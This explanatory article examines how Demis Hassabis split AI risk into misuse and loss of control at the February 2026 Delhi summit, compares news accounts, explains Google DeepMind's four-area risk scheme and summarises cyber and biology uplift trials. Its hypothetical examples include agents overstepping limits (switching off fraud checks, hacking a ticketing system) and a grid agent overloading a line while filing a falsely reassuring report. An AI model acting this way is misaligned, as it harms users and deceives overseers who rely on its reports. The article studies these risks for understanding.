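# Misuse and loss of control: how Demis Hassabis divided AI risk at the February 2026 Delhi summit

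## What Hassabis said at the Delhi summit

The India AI Impact Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence (AI) that the Indian government convened in New Delhi in February 2026. Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, spoke there several times and gave interviews to Bloomberg Television and the BBC. Both broadcasters reported that he described two main risks from AI, which were that malicious people would use helpful systems to do harm and that people would lose control of systems as they became more autonomous.

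The Delhi meeting was the fourth in a series of global summits (Singh and Cuéllar 2026, a podcast for the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace). The first, called the AI Safety Summit, was held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Seoul followed in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025, and by then the title no longer included the word "safety". Cuéllar, who heads Carnegie, is one of very few people who attended all four.

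The Delhi summit was the first of the four held in the Global South. The Tribune's *Today's AI cannot make long-term coherent plans* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency ANI, says it ran from 16 to 20 February at Bharat Mandapam, a convention centre. Bernama (2026), the Malaysian news agency, reports that it closed a day later, on Saturday. While the summit was still under way, ANI put attendance at more than 110 countries, 30 international organisations, about 20 heads of state or government and about 45 ministers. A photograph in Open's *Demis Hassabis Calls India AI Impact Summit a "Pivotal Moment"* (2026) shows the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, with Emmanuel Macron of France, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil and other leaders.

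Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it four years later. He and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He was chief executive of Google DeepMind when he spoke in Delhi in February 2026. On 5 August, Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that he would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, as ANI reported in *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026), so reports from October 2026 that call him chair are correct. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory as senior vice president. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, described the move as part of a larger restructuring that followed delayed models and a series of prominent departures.

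### Agents, AGI and the two risks

The systems discussed in Delhi were mostly large general-purpose models such as Google's Gemini. Engineers train these models on enormous amounts of text, code and images, after which they can answer questions, write programs and summarise documents. A plain chatbot stops after giving its answer, while an agentic system, or agent, works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser and choosing its own next action.

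Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to find out why customers cannot pay and fix the problem. The agent's model reads the request and picks a first action, such as opening the shop's error log. Ordinary software carries out that action and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The log shows a fault in the payment module, so the model opens the module's code. It changes a line, runs a test payment, gets an error and tries a different change. The model keeps choosing actions this way, without further instructions from the owner, until it judges that it has reached the goal or reaches a preset limit.

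Agents are useful because they can work without supervision, but that also worried Hassabis. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a report by Google Threat Intelligence Group, which follows criminal and state-backed hackers, defines agentic AI partly by this ability to carry out many steps "without constant human oversight".

Hassabis spoke at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bangalore on 17 February, the day before his first Delhi appearance. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) there as "a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities that humans can", according to the transcript in IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026). He uses the human standard because the brain is the only general intelligence known to exist. As a test for AGI, he suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did a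 few years later. He thought a system that could pass was still a few years off.

In Delhi, Hassabis listed weaknesses of the models of early 2026. They did not keep learning after they were trained and released. They could plan over short periods, but not over years as people do. They were also uneven. The Tribune quotes him calling them "jagged intelligences" that could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still make mistakes in elementary maths if a question was worded in a certain way.

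A dual-purpose technology (most writers say "dual-use") is one whose beneficial abilities can also do harm. For example, a program that finds weak points in software can help the software's owner repair them, but it can also help an attacker break in.

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, against the developer's wishes. Hassabis calls that person a "bad actor", a term that covers anyone from a lone swindler to a state. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, though writers also use the phrase for the path that leads there. In the online shop example, it is misuse if a thief tells an agent to find shops with the same payment fault and exploit it, because the agent is doing what its user wants. If the honest owner's agent gets rid of the error by switching off the shop's fraud checks, that alone is an unintended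 action, which the owner may notice and reverse. It becomes loss of control when the owner cannot find out what the agent did or cannot make it stop.

### The record, and the symposium on 18 February

There is a full transcript of one speech Hassabis gave in Delhi, but the interview that dealt most explicitly with control is available mainly through a journalist's summary.

| Date | Occasion | Form of the record | Both risks? |
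|---|---|---|---|
| 18 February | Keynote at the research symposium | Press reports with quotations | Misuse through examples; autonomy in passing |
| 19 February | Speech to the summit | Full transcript | Neither by name |
| By 19 February | Bloomberg Television interview | Bloomberg's article, with some sentences quoted | Yes, as a pair in the reporter's words |
| 20 February (publication) | BBC interview | The BBC's article, with short quotations | Yes, as a pair in the reporter's words |

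He also took part in a session for national leaders and company heads, which appears in Digital Watch's *Leaders' Plenary*.

Hassabis gave his keynote on 18 February at a Research Symposium on Enabling AI at Nation Scale. AI Spectrum India names the moderator as Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the department of data science and AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Most of the session concerned science and medicine. Metro Vaartha's *AI to revolutionise science, medicine; societal challenges need global cooperation* quotes Hassabis describing his message as one of "cautious optimism". His caution concerned both technical and societal problems. He expected researchers to solve the technical ones "given enough time and enough brain power", but thought the societal ones might be harder.

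Hassabis's remarks on misuse come from Outlook Business' *We Are at a Threshold Moment*, which quotes him calling AI "a dual-purpose technology". The magazine then paraphrases him as saying that the main concerns in the near term were cybersecurity and biosecurity (protection against dangerous organisms and toxins, including those made or released on purpose). It also paraphrases him as saying that current systems were already quite capable in cybersecurity, and that defensive uses of AI had to stay stronger than offensive ones. In the same passage, the magazine calls cybersecurity the biggest risk for countries all over the world and reports that incidents in India rose from about 1.03 million in 2022 to 2.27 million in 2024, but it does not attribute these statements to Hassabis.

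He also raised a difficulty with open-source AI. A company that runs a model on its own servers can fix or withdraw it for every user at once. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, which are the numbers set by training, and run the model without the developer's servers. If someone then finds a dangerous flaw, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the copies people already have. Outlook Business quotes Hassabis as calling such problems new and saying that they required global coordination.

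The general meaning of what Hassabis said in the session is fairly certain, but his exact wording is less so. The Tribune and Outlook Business quote the same passage, on what current models lack, differently. In The Tribune he says "I would say things like continual learning" and describes trained models as "kind of frozen". In Outlook Business he says "I would point to continual learning" and calls them "essentially frozen". The Tribune's version sounds more like speech, so Outlook Business most likely tidied its quotations. CEOInterviews' *Demis Hassabis on international cooperation*, a transcription of a video from the Indian broadcaster Firstpost, has him saying that reducing some of the risks is "going to need international cooperation", and Outlook Business prints almost exactly those words as its own paraphrase. He probably did say "dual-purpose", since CEOInterviews' profile of him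 records the same expression from other appearances.

The reports of this session barely mention the second risk, loss of control. The Tribune quotes Hassabis saying that the summit came at a critical time "as we start seeing more autonomous agentic AI systems". Here he treats autonomy as a reason for urgency, but does not yet present it alongside misuse as one of two main dangers.

### The speech on 19 February

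Hassabis spoke to the full summit the next day, in a 15-minute slot that began at 1:30. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Demis Hassabis* (2026) is the most complete record of anything he said in Delhi. It contains no mention of bad actors, misuse or losing control, and the word "risk" does not appear in his part of it.

Hassabis spent most of the speech on AI's promise. He called AI "a force multiplier for human ingenuity", described AlphaFold as a first example of what it could do for science, and praised Indian research. He estimated that AGI would have ten times the effect of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, unfolding over about a decade instead of a century. He then said that the main way to make this go well was to use the scientific method to find out what the systems can do, and "to build good guardrails and monitoring systems". "Guardrails" is his usual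 word for safeguards, meaning any measures that prevent, detect or limit harm from an AI system. He said their purpose was to make sure that the systems "serve the purposes that we want".

That last phrase fits either risk. A model that helps a criminal write malicious code serves a purpose that its developer and the public do not want, and so does an agent that switches off a shop's fraud checks. Guardrails and monitoring are useful in both cases. The speech is good evidence that Hassabis wanted safeguards, and that he wanted governments, artists, social scientists and philosophers to join technologists in dealing with the matter. But it does not support a two-part division, and citing it as the source of that division confuses it with another occasion.

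Speech-recognition software seems to have produced the Digital Watch transcript, so small words could be wrong. The speaker's name appears as "Damis" in one place and "Hesibus" in another, the Indian telecoms company Jio appears as "Geo", and one phrase appears four times in a row. The summary above the transcript is also firmer than the speech. It has Hassabis warning that AGI is "likely" to appear within the next five years, but in the transcript he says "maybe".

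The day before, Outlook Business and Metro Vaartha both reported from the symposium that he saw AGI on the horizon in perhaps five to eight years, which from February 2026 means 2031 to 2034. "Maybe within the next five years" means by early 2031. The two ranges meet in 2031, and he hedged both, so the difference hardly amounts to a change of mind. His later remarks were closer to the shorter estimate. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), from May, he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 and had begun to think 2029 possible. In August, ANI quoted him calling it "close at hand".

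### The two interviews

The division into two risks comes from the interviews. Deccan Chronicle reprinted Bloomberg's article as *Google DeepMind CEO Warns of AI Risks, Calls for Global Cooperation*. According to the reporter, Hassabis identified two major categories: bad actors who repurpose beneficial technologies for harm, and technical risks that come with increasingly autonomous systems. This is a paraphrase, so "categories", "technical risks" and the neat pairing are Bloomberg's wording and not necessarily his.

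The article then quotes Hassabis directly, but only on the second risk. As systems become more autonomous, he said, "they'll be more useful, more agent-like". They would also have more potential for risk and for "doing things that maybe we didn't intend when we designed them". He presents the benefit and the danger as results of the same development, as in the shop example. He words the danger mildly, speaking of potential, adding a "maybe" and describing the harm as a departure from what the designers intended.

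Some of that mildness is missing from GMT8 Press' *DeepMind CEO warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for global cooperation* (2026), a news flash dated 19 February. It prints the same remark in quotation marks but in different words, as if somebody had translated it out of English and back. In this version the systems are "more likely to bring risks", without the "maybe". The flash is useful mainly for its date, which shows that the interview took place by 19 February.

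Elsewhere in the Bloomberg conversation, Hassabis doubted whether existing institutions were strong enough for what was coming, according to the reporter's paraphrase. He said AI would cross borders because it is digital, and he asked for international cooperation or "at least minimum standards" for its deployment.

The BBC published its interview with Hassabis on Friday 20 February. Its article puts "bad actors" in quotation marks, so that phrase is his, but it paraphrases his concern about losing control of systems as they grow more powerful. Bernama carried a retelling by the Turkish agency Anadolu, which replaced "bad actors" with "malicious users" and described the loss of control as happening "eventually". Each change is minor, but together they show why an exact phrase from a third-hand report is poor evidence for what Hassabis thinks about timing or about who the culprits are.

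The two accounts differ more on the second risk. Bloomberg quotes Hassabis on systems that do unintended things, while the BBC reports that he was worried about people losing control. The BBC's claim is stronger, because engineers often find unintended behaviour in software and usually correct it, and control is lost only if correction fails. Only the weaker claim is in Hassabis's own words, since the BBC journalist paraphrased him.

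Earlier interviews also support the stronger claim, so it would be a mistake to treat it as the BBC's invention. Hassabis had talked about bad actors and agentic systems in an interview with Axios (2025) a year before. In June 2025, Eadicicco and Stewart reported for CNN, in *Google's DeepMind CEO says there are bigger risks to worry about*, that he feared AI in the wrong hands and a lack of guardrails to keep autonomous models under control. He said, "Both of those risks are important, challenging ones". "Under control" is again the reporters' phrase, but he counted two risks and accepted both. Three news organisations separately heard the same pair from him, so it is reasonable to call the division his, provided that nobody presents "loss of control" as a quotation from Delhi.

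The BBC also asked whether he could slow the technology down to give experts more time to work on the problems. Two days earlier he had said that solving the technical problems depended on having enough time, so the question addressed a weak point in his position. He answered that his company had a part to play but was "only one player in the ecosystem". That answer concerns his company's power to slow development. If Google DeepMind paused alone, its competitors could carry on, and the pause might gain little time. His answer leaves open whether he would want a slower pace if every developer agreed to one. He said that the industry wanted "smart regulation" aimed at "the real risks" and, in Bernama's account, acknowledged that regulators were struggling to keep up.

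### Who said that Google disables abusive accounts

Hassabis has also been credited with saying in these interviews that Google disables the accounts of people who abuse its AI, but that attribution is unsupported.

The statement appears in a short summary of his warnings by the Indian news site NewsBytes. The site presented it in its own voice as a fact about Google, next to a mention of Google's Responsible AI Progress Report. The statement does not appear in Bloomberg's article, the BBC's article, the transcript of the 19 February speech, or the press reports of the symposium.

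The line about disabling accounts does not come from the report that NewsBytes mentioned either. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) has a passage on monitoring and enforcement, which describes how Google combines automated systems with human reviewers to detect behaviour "that suggests misuse of our consumer products", but the report does not mention disabling accounts. The announcement by Richardson and King (2026), *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, dated 18 February, has no such line either, although NewsBytes echoes its wording about 25 years of insight into user trust.

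A much closer match appeared on 12 February, before the summit opened, in Google Threat Intelligence Group's report on hackers' use of AI. The group wrote that Google disrupts malicious activity "by disabling the projects and accounts associated with bad actors". A companion post by Google (2026) repeated the point about accounts. NewsBytes' sentence is so similar to the group's that it probably came from there, though there is no proof. The two sources would have been easy to mix up because Hassabis also used the phrase "bad actors" in the BBC interview.

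Google's own documents report that it disables accounts, and they list particular groups and the action it took against them. Hassabis is not documented as having mentioned this practice in Delhi.

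## How the two categories are divided and where the division came from

The two risks Hassabis named in Delhi, misuse and loss of control, differ in where the harm begins. Misuse begins with a person who wants something harmful and finds a system that can help, while loss of control begins with a system that does something harmful neither its user nor its developer asked for. A rough way to tell them apart is to ask whether the harm would still happen with a well-meaning user. If it would, the problem is in the system, and otherwise it is misuse.

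The distinction matters because the two problems need different remedies. A developer can deal with a malicious user by making the system refuse harmful requests, or by keeping its most dangerous abilities away from the public. If the user is honest but the system misbehaves, the developer instead has to train the system differently or limit what it can do. The remedies can conflict, because a system that reliably does what its user wants is also more useful to a criminal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think techniques without this drawback are possible in principle.

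### Earlier versions, from 2024 to January 2026

Hassabis was already dividing the risks this way in 2024, when he described two worries on Google DeepMind's podcast. One was harmful use by individuals or nations, and the other was the AI itself "going off the rails" as it came closer to AGI. He said the two needed different solutions but did not elaborate. He also said that deception was the dangerous ability he most wanted to test for, because if a system can deceive its testers, nobody can trust its other test results.

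In August 2024 Walter Isaacson asked Hassabis about an open letter he had signed, which called for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI. According to the transcript in PBS's *CEO of Google DeepMind* (2024), he spoke of "runaway systems" and bad actors, and said both might turn out to be very unlikely. He wanted to make sure that agents with a goal would not "do something else on the side that we didn't intend". He told Bloomberg almost the same thing in Delhi eighteen months later.

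At the Paris summit in February 2025, Hassabis talked mostly about misuse rather than presenting the two risks as a pair. Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* quotes him predicting that companies will build powerful agents because they are more useful, and warning that such systems "become even more powerful in the wrong hands, too". Here, autonomy is a factor that makes misuse worse, not a separate danger.

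Hassabis gave the fullest early version of the division in a spring 2025 interview with TIME. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, asked him to describe the worst case, and he answered with "the two main buckets of risk". The first was that bad actors, from individuals to rogue nations, would repurpose a dual-purpose technology. He called keeping them out while giving good actors access a hard conundrum. The second was "risk from the technology itself" as it became more autonomous. He asked how people could stay in charge of such systems, understand what they were doing, and build guardrails that highly capable, self-improving systems could not move.

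TIME condensed and edited the interview, but the pairing there is Hassabis's own, while the reports from Delhi have it only in paraphrase.

Hassabis was less sure about loss of control than about misuse. When Perrigo asked whether AI systems were likely to seek power and deceive people, Hassabis said that the risk was unknown. He said there was some evidence that control might be easier than the most pessimistic researchers expected, but he still considered the risk significant. He was more certain about misuse, saying that a system that can find cures could also find toxins if somebody inverted its goals.

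CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*, from around the same time, reports the same two fears, along with a concern that companies competing for dominance might not make safety a priority. In June 2025, Eadicicco and Stewart's *Google's DeepMind CEO has two worries when it comes to AI* contrasted these fears with mass unemployment, which worried Hassabis less. He expected new and better jobs to replace some of those lost, although he thought society would have to find a way to share the gains. His "two main risks" are therefore the ones he ranks highest, and he has never offered them as a complete list.

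By December 2025, Hassabis was describing misuse as nearly a present danger. In Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025), he said that cyberattacks on energy and water infrastructure were "probably almost already happening now", though perhaps not yet with very sophisticated AI. In the same conversation, he called the chance that advanced systems would get past their guardrails "non-zero", but Axios left that remark out of its article.

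Hassabis gave the last version before Delhi at Davos in January 2026, in a discussion that the World Economic Forum transcribed with speech-recognition software. He again spoke of bad actors and dual-purpose technology, and then of what he called "the technical risk problem", which he considered very tractable if researchers had enough time and worked together. Deccan Chronicle's reprint of the Bloomberg article uses the phrase "technical risks" for the second category, so the reporter's paraphrase was probably close to what Hassabis said. In Davos he also said that a slightly slower pace might be good if developers and countries coordinated. He did not repeat this when the BBC asked him about slowing down a month later.

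Hassabis's account of misuse hardly changed over these eighteen months. He said that anyone from one person to a state could repurpose something built for good. He also kept linking loss of control to growing autonomy, but described it variously as a system going off the rails, people failing to stay in charge, and unintended behaviour. In Paris he had said that agents would be more dangerous in the wrong hands for the same reason that they would be more useful, and in Delhi he applied that reasoning to unintended behaviour. He otherwise added little to the division in Delhi, where the main novelty was the setting, a summit full of heads of government. By September, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) was presenting nearly the same pair, people weaponising AI or losing control of it, as what experts in general worried about.

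### The four areas in Google DeepMind's paper

In April 2025, Google DeepMind published a more detailed scheme in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The paper distinguishes four areas of risk and concentrates on two of them. Hassabis is not one of its 30 authors, but Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, is. Hassabis was already using his division by 2024, so it cannot have come from this paper, but the paper is his laboratory's most careful account of the reasoning behind such a division.

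The paper is about severe harm, meaning incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". A single car crash falls well below that bar, human extinction is clearly above it, and Shah and colleagues leave the cases in between for society to decide. Their definitions also apply to smaller harms.

| Area | Definition | Main driver |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user intentionally gets the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary |
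| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary |
| Mistakes | The system directly causes harm through a short series of outputs, without knowing that it will | The real world is complex |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or systems together cause harm that a change to any single one would not have prevented | Incentives, culture and similar pressures |

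*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) summarises the scheme for a wider audience and calls the third area "accidents". Its example of misalignment is an agent that, when asked to book cinema tickets, hacks into the ticketing system and takes seats that are already occupied.

An investigator classifying a harm can first check whether the user asked for it or intended it. If so, it is misuse. If not, the investigator has to find out whether the system "knew" it was causing harm its developers did not want.

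Shah and colleagues use "know" in a very broad sense that does not require the system to be conscious or able to explain itself. They ask whether the reason for the harm was intrinsic, meaning that the system could in principle predict the reason, which must therefore be present in the system or its training. A reason the model cannot put into words still counts if researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to detect it. If the reason was intrinsic and the designers would not endorse it, the harm was misalignment. If the reason lay only in the surroundings, the harm was a mistake. In one of the paper's examples, a system tells a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral and nobody had told the system.

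Under this definition, misalignment covers much more than the scheming machines of science fiction. It includes software that rejects loan applicants because they belong to a minority, since the bias is inside the model, and a chatbot that praises whatever argument its user likes because human raters rewarded it for agreeing with them. This breadth has a practical advantage, because engineers can in principle find misalignment by examining only the model, at least for a particular input. For the other three areas, they also have to examine how and where people use it.

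Mistakes differ from structural risks in how long the cause takes to develop. A mistake happens quickly enough that the surrounding society stays roughly the same, while structural harm builds up over a period in which people could, in principle, have stepped in. The four areas can overlap, and Shah and colleagues do not claim that they cover every risk. They group risks by remedy, so for a mixed case they would start by combining the remedies from each area involved.

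The researchers leave mistakes out of the rest of the paper because they think severe harm from them is much less likely. No adversary is searching for a gap in the defences, so ordinary safety engineering works well, such as testing, releasing a system in stages, or checking each action before the system carries it out. Defences that developers have already built against attackers should also stop many mistakes. The researchers allow for two exceptions. An AI system doing original research could invent something destructive without recognising the danger, and military competition could lead people to deploy a system despite the risks. The first exception is especially relevant to Google DeepMind because scientific discovery is the use of AI that Hassabis promotes most.

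The paper sets structural risks aside for a different reason. It describes them as a much bigger category, in which each problem often needs its own solution and may require new norms or institutions that an AI developer cannot create alone. The paper therefore concentrates on two areas because of what a laboratory can do with technical work, as well as how likely each kind of harm is. Neither this focus nor Hassabis's two categories should be taken as evidence that structural risks are minor, especially as he said in Delhi that the societal problems might prove harder than the technical ones.

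### One power cut with four possible causes

Suppose an overloaded transmission line burns out and leaves a city without electricity. The following four versions of this event would look the same to residents.

In the first case, an attacker tells an agent to break into the grid operator's control system and overload the line, and the agent does so. This is misuse, because the user intended the harm and the agent's developer did not. Hassabis described this kind of attack on energy infrastructure in December 2025.

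In the second case, there is no attacker. The grid operator's own agent is tasked with keeping electricity costs down, and the cheapest supply comes through this line. The agent's data show that the line is at its limit, but the agent sends the power through anyway and reports a lower figure to the control room, because its training rewarded low costs and reassuring reports. This is misalignment because the reason for the harm is inside the system and its designers would not endorse it. It would be misalignment even without the false report, since Shah and colleagues include harm that a system doesn't try to hide.

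The third version is close to an example in their paper. An inspector has found damage to the line but has told only a colleague, by phone. The agent's records show the line as sound, so it sends a normal load through and the weakened line burns out. This is a mistake, because the agent could not have known about the damage. If the inspector's warning had been in the agent's records, and the agent had skipped it because its training had taught it to skip such notes, the reason would be intrinsic and the same power cut would count as misalignment. An investigator would need the agent's records, and probably the model as well, to tell the two cases apart, because the burnt line would not show which had happened.

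The fourth version is an example of structural risk. Several competing companies use agents that charge large batteries whenever electricity is cheap. Each agent does what its owner wants and stays within the limit on its own connection. Over a year more companies join in, and because all the agents respond to the same price, the jumps in demand grow. One evening they all start charging within the same minute and overload the line. Correcting one company's agent would have made little difference, and a company that held back alone would have lost money to its rivals. The grid operator had a year in which it could have made the companies charge at different times.

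### How the Delhi wording compares

The attacker in the first version is one of Hassabis's bad actors. His description of the second risk, systems "doing things that maybe we didn't intend", covers both the agent that hid the overload and the agent that lacked the inspector's warning. It is broader than misalignment because it also includes simple mistakes. Telecom Live's *From India AI Summit stage, Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis cautions everyone* gives a stronger version, things that designers "never intended", but it is no narrower. The battery agents fit his description badly because each did exactly what its designers intended, and only the combined result was unwanted.

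In the BBC's version, which MyJoyOnline reprinted, the second risk is that people lose control of AI systems as those systems become more powerful. Shah and colleagues do not treat loss of control as a separate area, because it is an outcome with several possible causes. They would classify deliberately setting a system free as misuse, an escape that nobody intended as misalignment, and a gradual handover of so many decisions that people no longer steer events as a structural risk. The BBC's version can therefore include the work of a bad actor. Hassabis's comments to TIME about staying in charge of highly capable systems are closer to misalignment than either of the Delhi wordings, and are probably the best guide to what he means by the second risk.

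Unintended behaviour can come from a mistake or from misalignment, and the distinction matters because greater ability affects them differently. Shah and colleagues expect more capable systems to make fewer mistakes, since mistakes come from a lack of ability or information. They also warn that people find it harder to supervise a system as its abilities exceed their own. A more capable grid agent might work out from small changes in voltage that the line was damaged, but if it were misaligned, it could also write a false report that the control room would be less likely to question.

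## Misuse: how a useful system is turned to harm

Misuse leads to serious harm only when someone with a harmful aim gets access to a capable model and the model gives them help they could not easily have found elsewhere. They must then carry out the remaining steps, such as buying equipment, getting past a company's security or persuading readers that a forged document is real.

Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available means, such as a search engine or a textbook. A chatbot provides almost no uplift by repeating an encyclopaedia article about a poison, because anyone can find the article in a minute. It may provide a good deal by explaining why a beginner's program keeps crashing, even though that answer looks harmless.

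Developers have some control over who uses their models. OpenAI does not allow people to use ChatGPT from Russia, but Russian operators got around this with VPNs, which disguise a user's location, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Anthropic offers one Claude model in two forms, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Neither kind of control works for an open-weight model, because people run their own copies.

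### Why the weakest step matters most

Suppose a harmful project has three steps. A certain kind of attacker has an 80% chance of producing a workable plan, then a 2% chance of getting the practical work right, and then a 50% chance of using the result as intended. All three steps have to succeed, so the project's chance of success is 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.8%. The table uses invented numbers to compare two kinds of AI help.

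| Situation | Plan | Practical work | Use | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 80% | 2% | 50% | 0.8% |
| AI makes the plan perfect | 100% | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| AI helps with the practical work | 80% | 40% | 50% | 16% |

Perfect planning advice hardly changes the danger, because most attackers who could not plan would have failed at the practical work anyway. Help with the practical work makes success twenty times as likely. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* applies the same arithmetic to laboratory tasks, multiplying the chances of success at each task to get the chance of completing the series.

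The weakest step differs between attackers. A trained biologist may be good at laboratory work but bad at evading the police, while a state may already have experts for every step, so AI would only make it faster. AI can also change how many people try. If 1,000 people attempt the project without AI, about eight succeed. If 5,000 people try because a chatbot persuaded them that they could do it, about 40 succeed, even if the chatbot doesn't improve their skills.

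### Cybersecurity: the same skill on both sides

Hassabis named cybersecurity and biosecurity as the main near-term concerns. A cyberattack takes place almost entirely on computers, so an AI agent can in principle help with every step.

Attackers look for vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in a program that let an outsider make it do something its owner does not want. To find one, a person or a model reads the code, guesses which situations the programmer failed to allow for, and tests the guess. Defenders do the same work, but then correct the mistake instead of exploiting it. A developer therefore cannot easily make a model that is good at finding vulnerabilities for defenders but bad at finding them for attackers.

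Defenders have some advantages. They usually have the full source code and can search it for flaws before they release the program. But they have to fix every serious flaw and then get the fix onto every machine, while an attacker may need only one unpatched flaw.

Suppose a software company and a criminal gang have equally good models and find the same flaw on the same day. The company takes two days to write a fix, and its slower customers take another 30 days to install it. The gang needs ten days to build a working attack, so those customers are exposed for 22 days. If both sides then get a better model, which cuts the company's work to almost nothing and the gang's to one day, the exposure grows to 29 days. The customers still take 30 days to install the fix, so in this example an equal improvement on both sides helps the attacker.

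Hassabis said in Delhi that defence must stay ahead. Whether it does therefore depends heavily on how fast people install corrections and who gets the strongest models first. If the company in the example had the better model a month before the gang, most customers would be safe before the gang started looking. Partly for this kind of reason, Anthropic limits access to Mythos to vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the model as useful "both for good and for harm" in cybersecurity and biology. A head start does not help with old software that nobody maintains, and it ends when attackers get a comparable model.

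*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI helps non-expert attackers. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned the study from RAND, an American research organisation. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted practice attacks, about half with AI models and half without. For complete attacks, the differences between the groups were mostly too small to rule out chance, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds.

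The novices gained most on the opening questions. The researchers think AI gave them some mix of basic skills and motivation to carry on. A tool could increase the number of people who try in this way. Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, so the trial measured the models together with their safeguards. It also used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which are much weaker than those of late 2026. Anthropic wrote in a September 2026 system card, the safety document it publishes with a model, that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cyber abilities of any models it had released.

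### Biosecurity: what uplift trials have found

In May 2026, Hassabis predicted that AI could speed up chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats within 12 to 18 months, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Demis Hassabis isn't shying away from AI's biggest questions* (2026). Before the Delhi summit, Greg Butchello of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, had complained that the overlap of AI and biology was getting too little attention.

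A biological attack requires physical work, and text from a chatbot can help with that only indirectly. Researchers therefore run uplift trials, in which they give several groups the same task but let only some use AI. The others usually have the internet, since the question is what AI adds to it. The graders should not know who had AI. Instead of making a weapon, participants answer questions, write plans or practise safer laboratory tasks that require similar skills.

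AI has helped most when the task was to answer questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

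The models alone often scored higher than novices using them. In those cases the novices added little or overruled correct answers, so the trial partly measured what the models knew. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

The evidence on planning is more mixed. In a 2025 trial by Anthropic, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources and another also had Claude without its safeguards, according to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Zhang and colleagues write that Anthropic's trials showed notable uplift and contributed to the company's decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4. The institute recorded no such trial at the six other developers it reviewed, including Google DeepMind.

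Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, report a much larger study, which Amazon ran on an unreleased model. The 527 participants, who had a little scientific training, planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks on paper. Some planned with AI, some with only the internet, and some made a plan without AI and revised it with AI on a second day. The researchers counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the scoring range, and appeared in both new and revised plans.

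Only the radiological plans met that standard. Amazon then added safeguards in this area, and a repeat test no longer found material uplift. Biology showed the least uplift of the four fields, even though reviewers rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of the AI-assisted biological plans. No participant revised a plan without AI, so part of any improvement on the second day could have come from having more time. This makes the negative result for biology more convincing, because the extra time could only have made AI look more helpful.

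The third kind of trial takes place in a laboratory. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

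Four of the 77 people with AI completed all the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could not have detected a modest effect. The AI group did better on most individual tasks and got further through the intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The data fit anything from a slight hindrance to considerable help, but they make a fourfold gain like the one on written questions unlikely.

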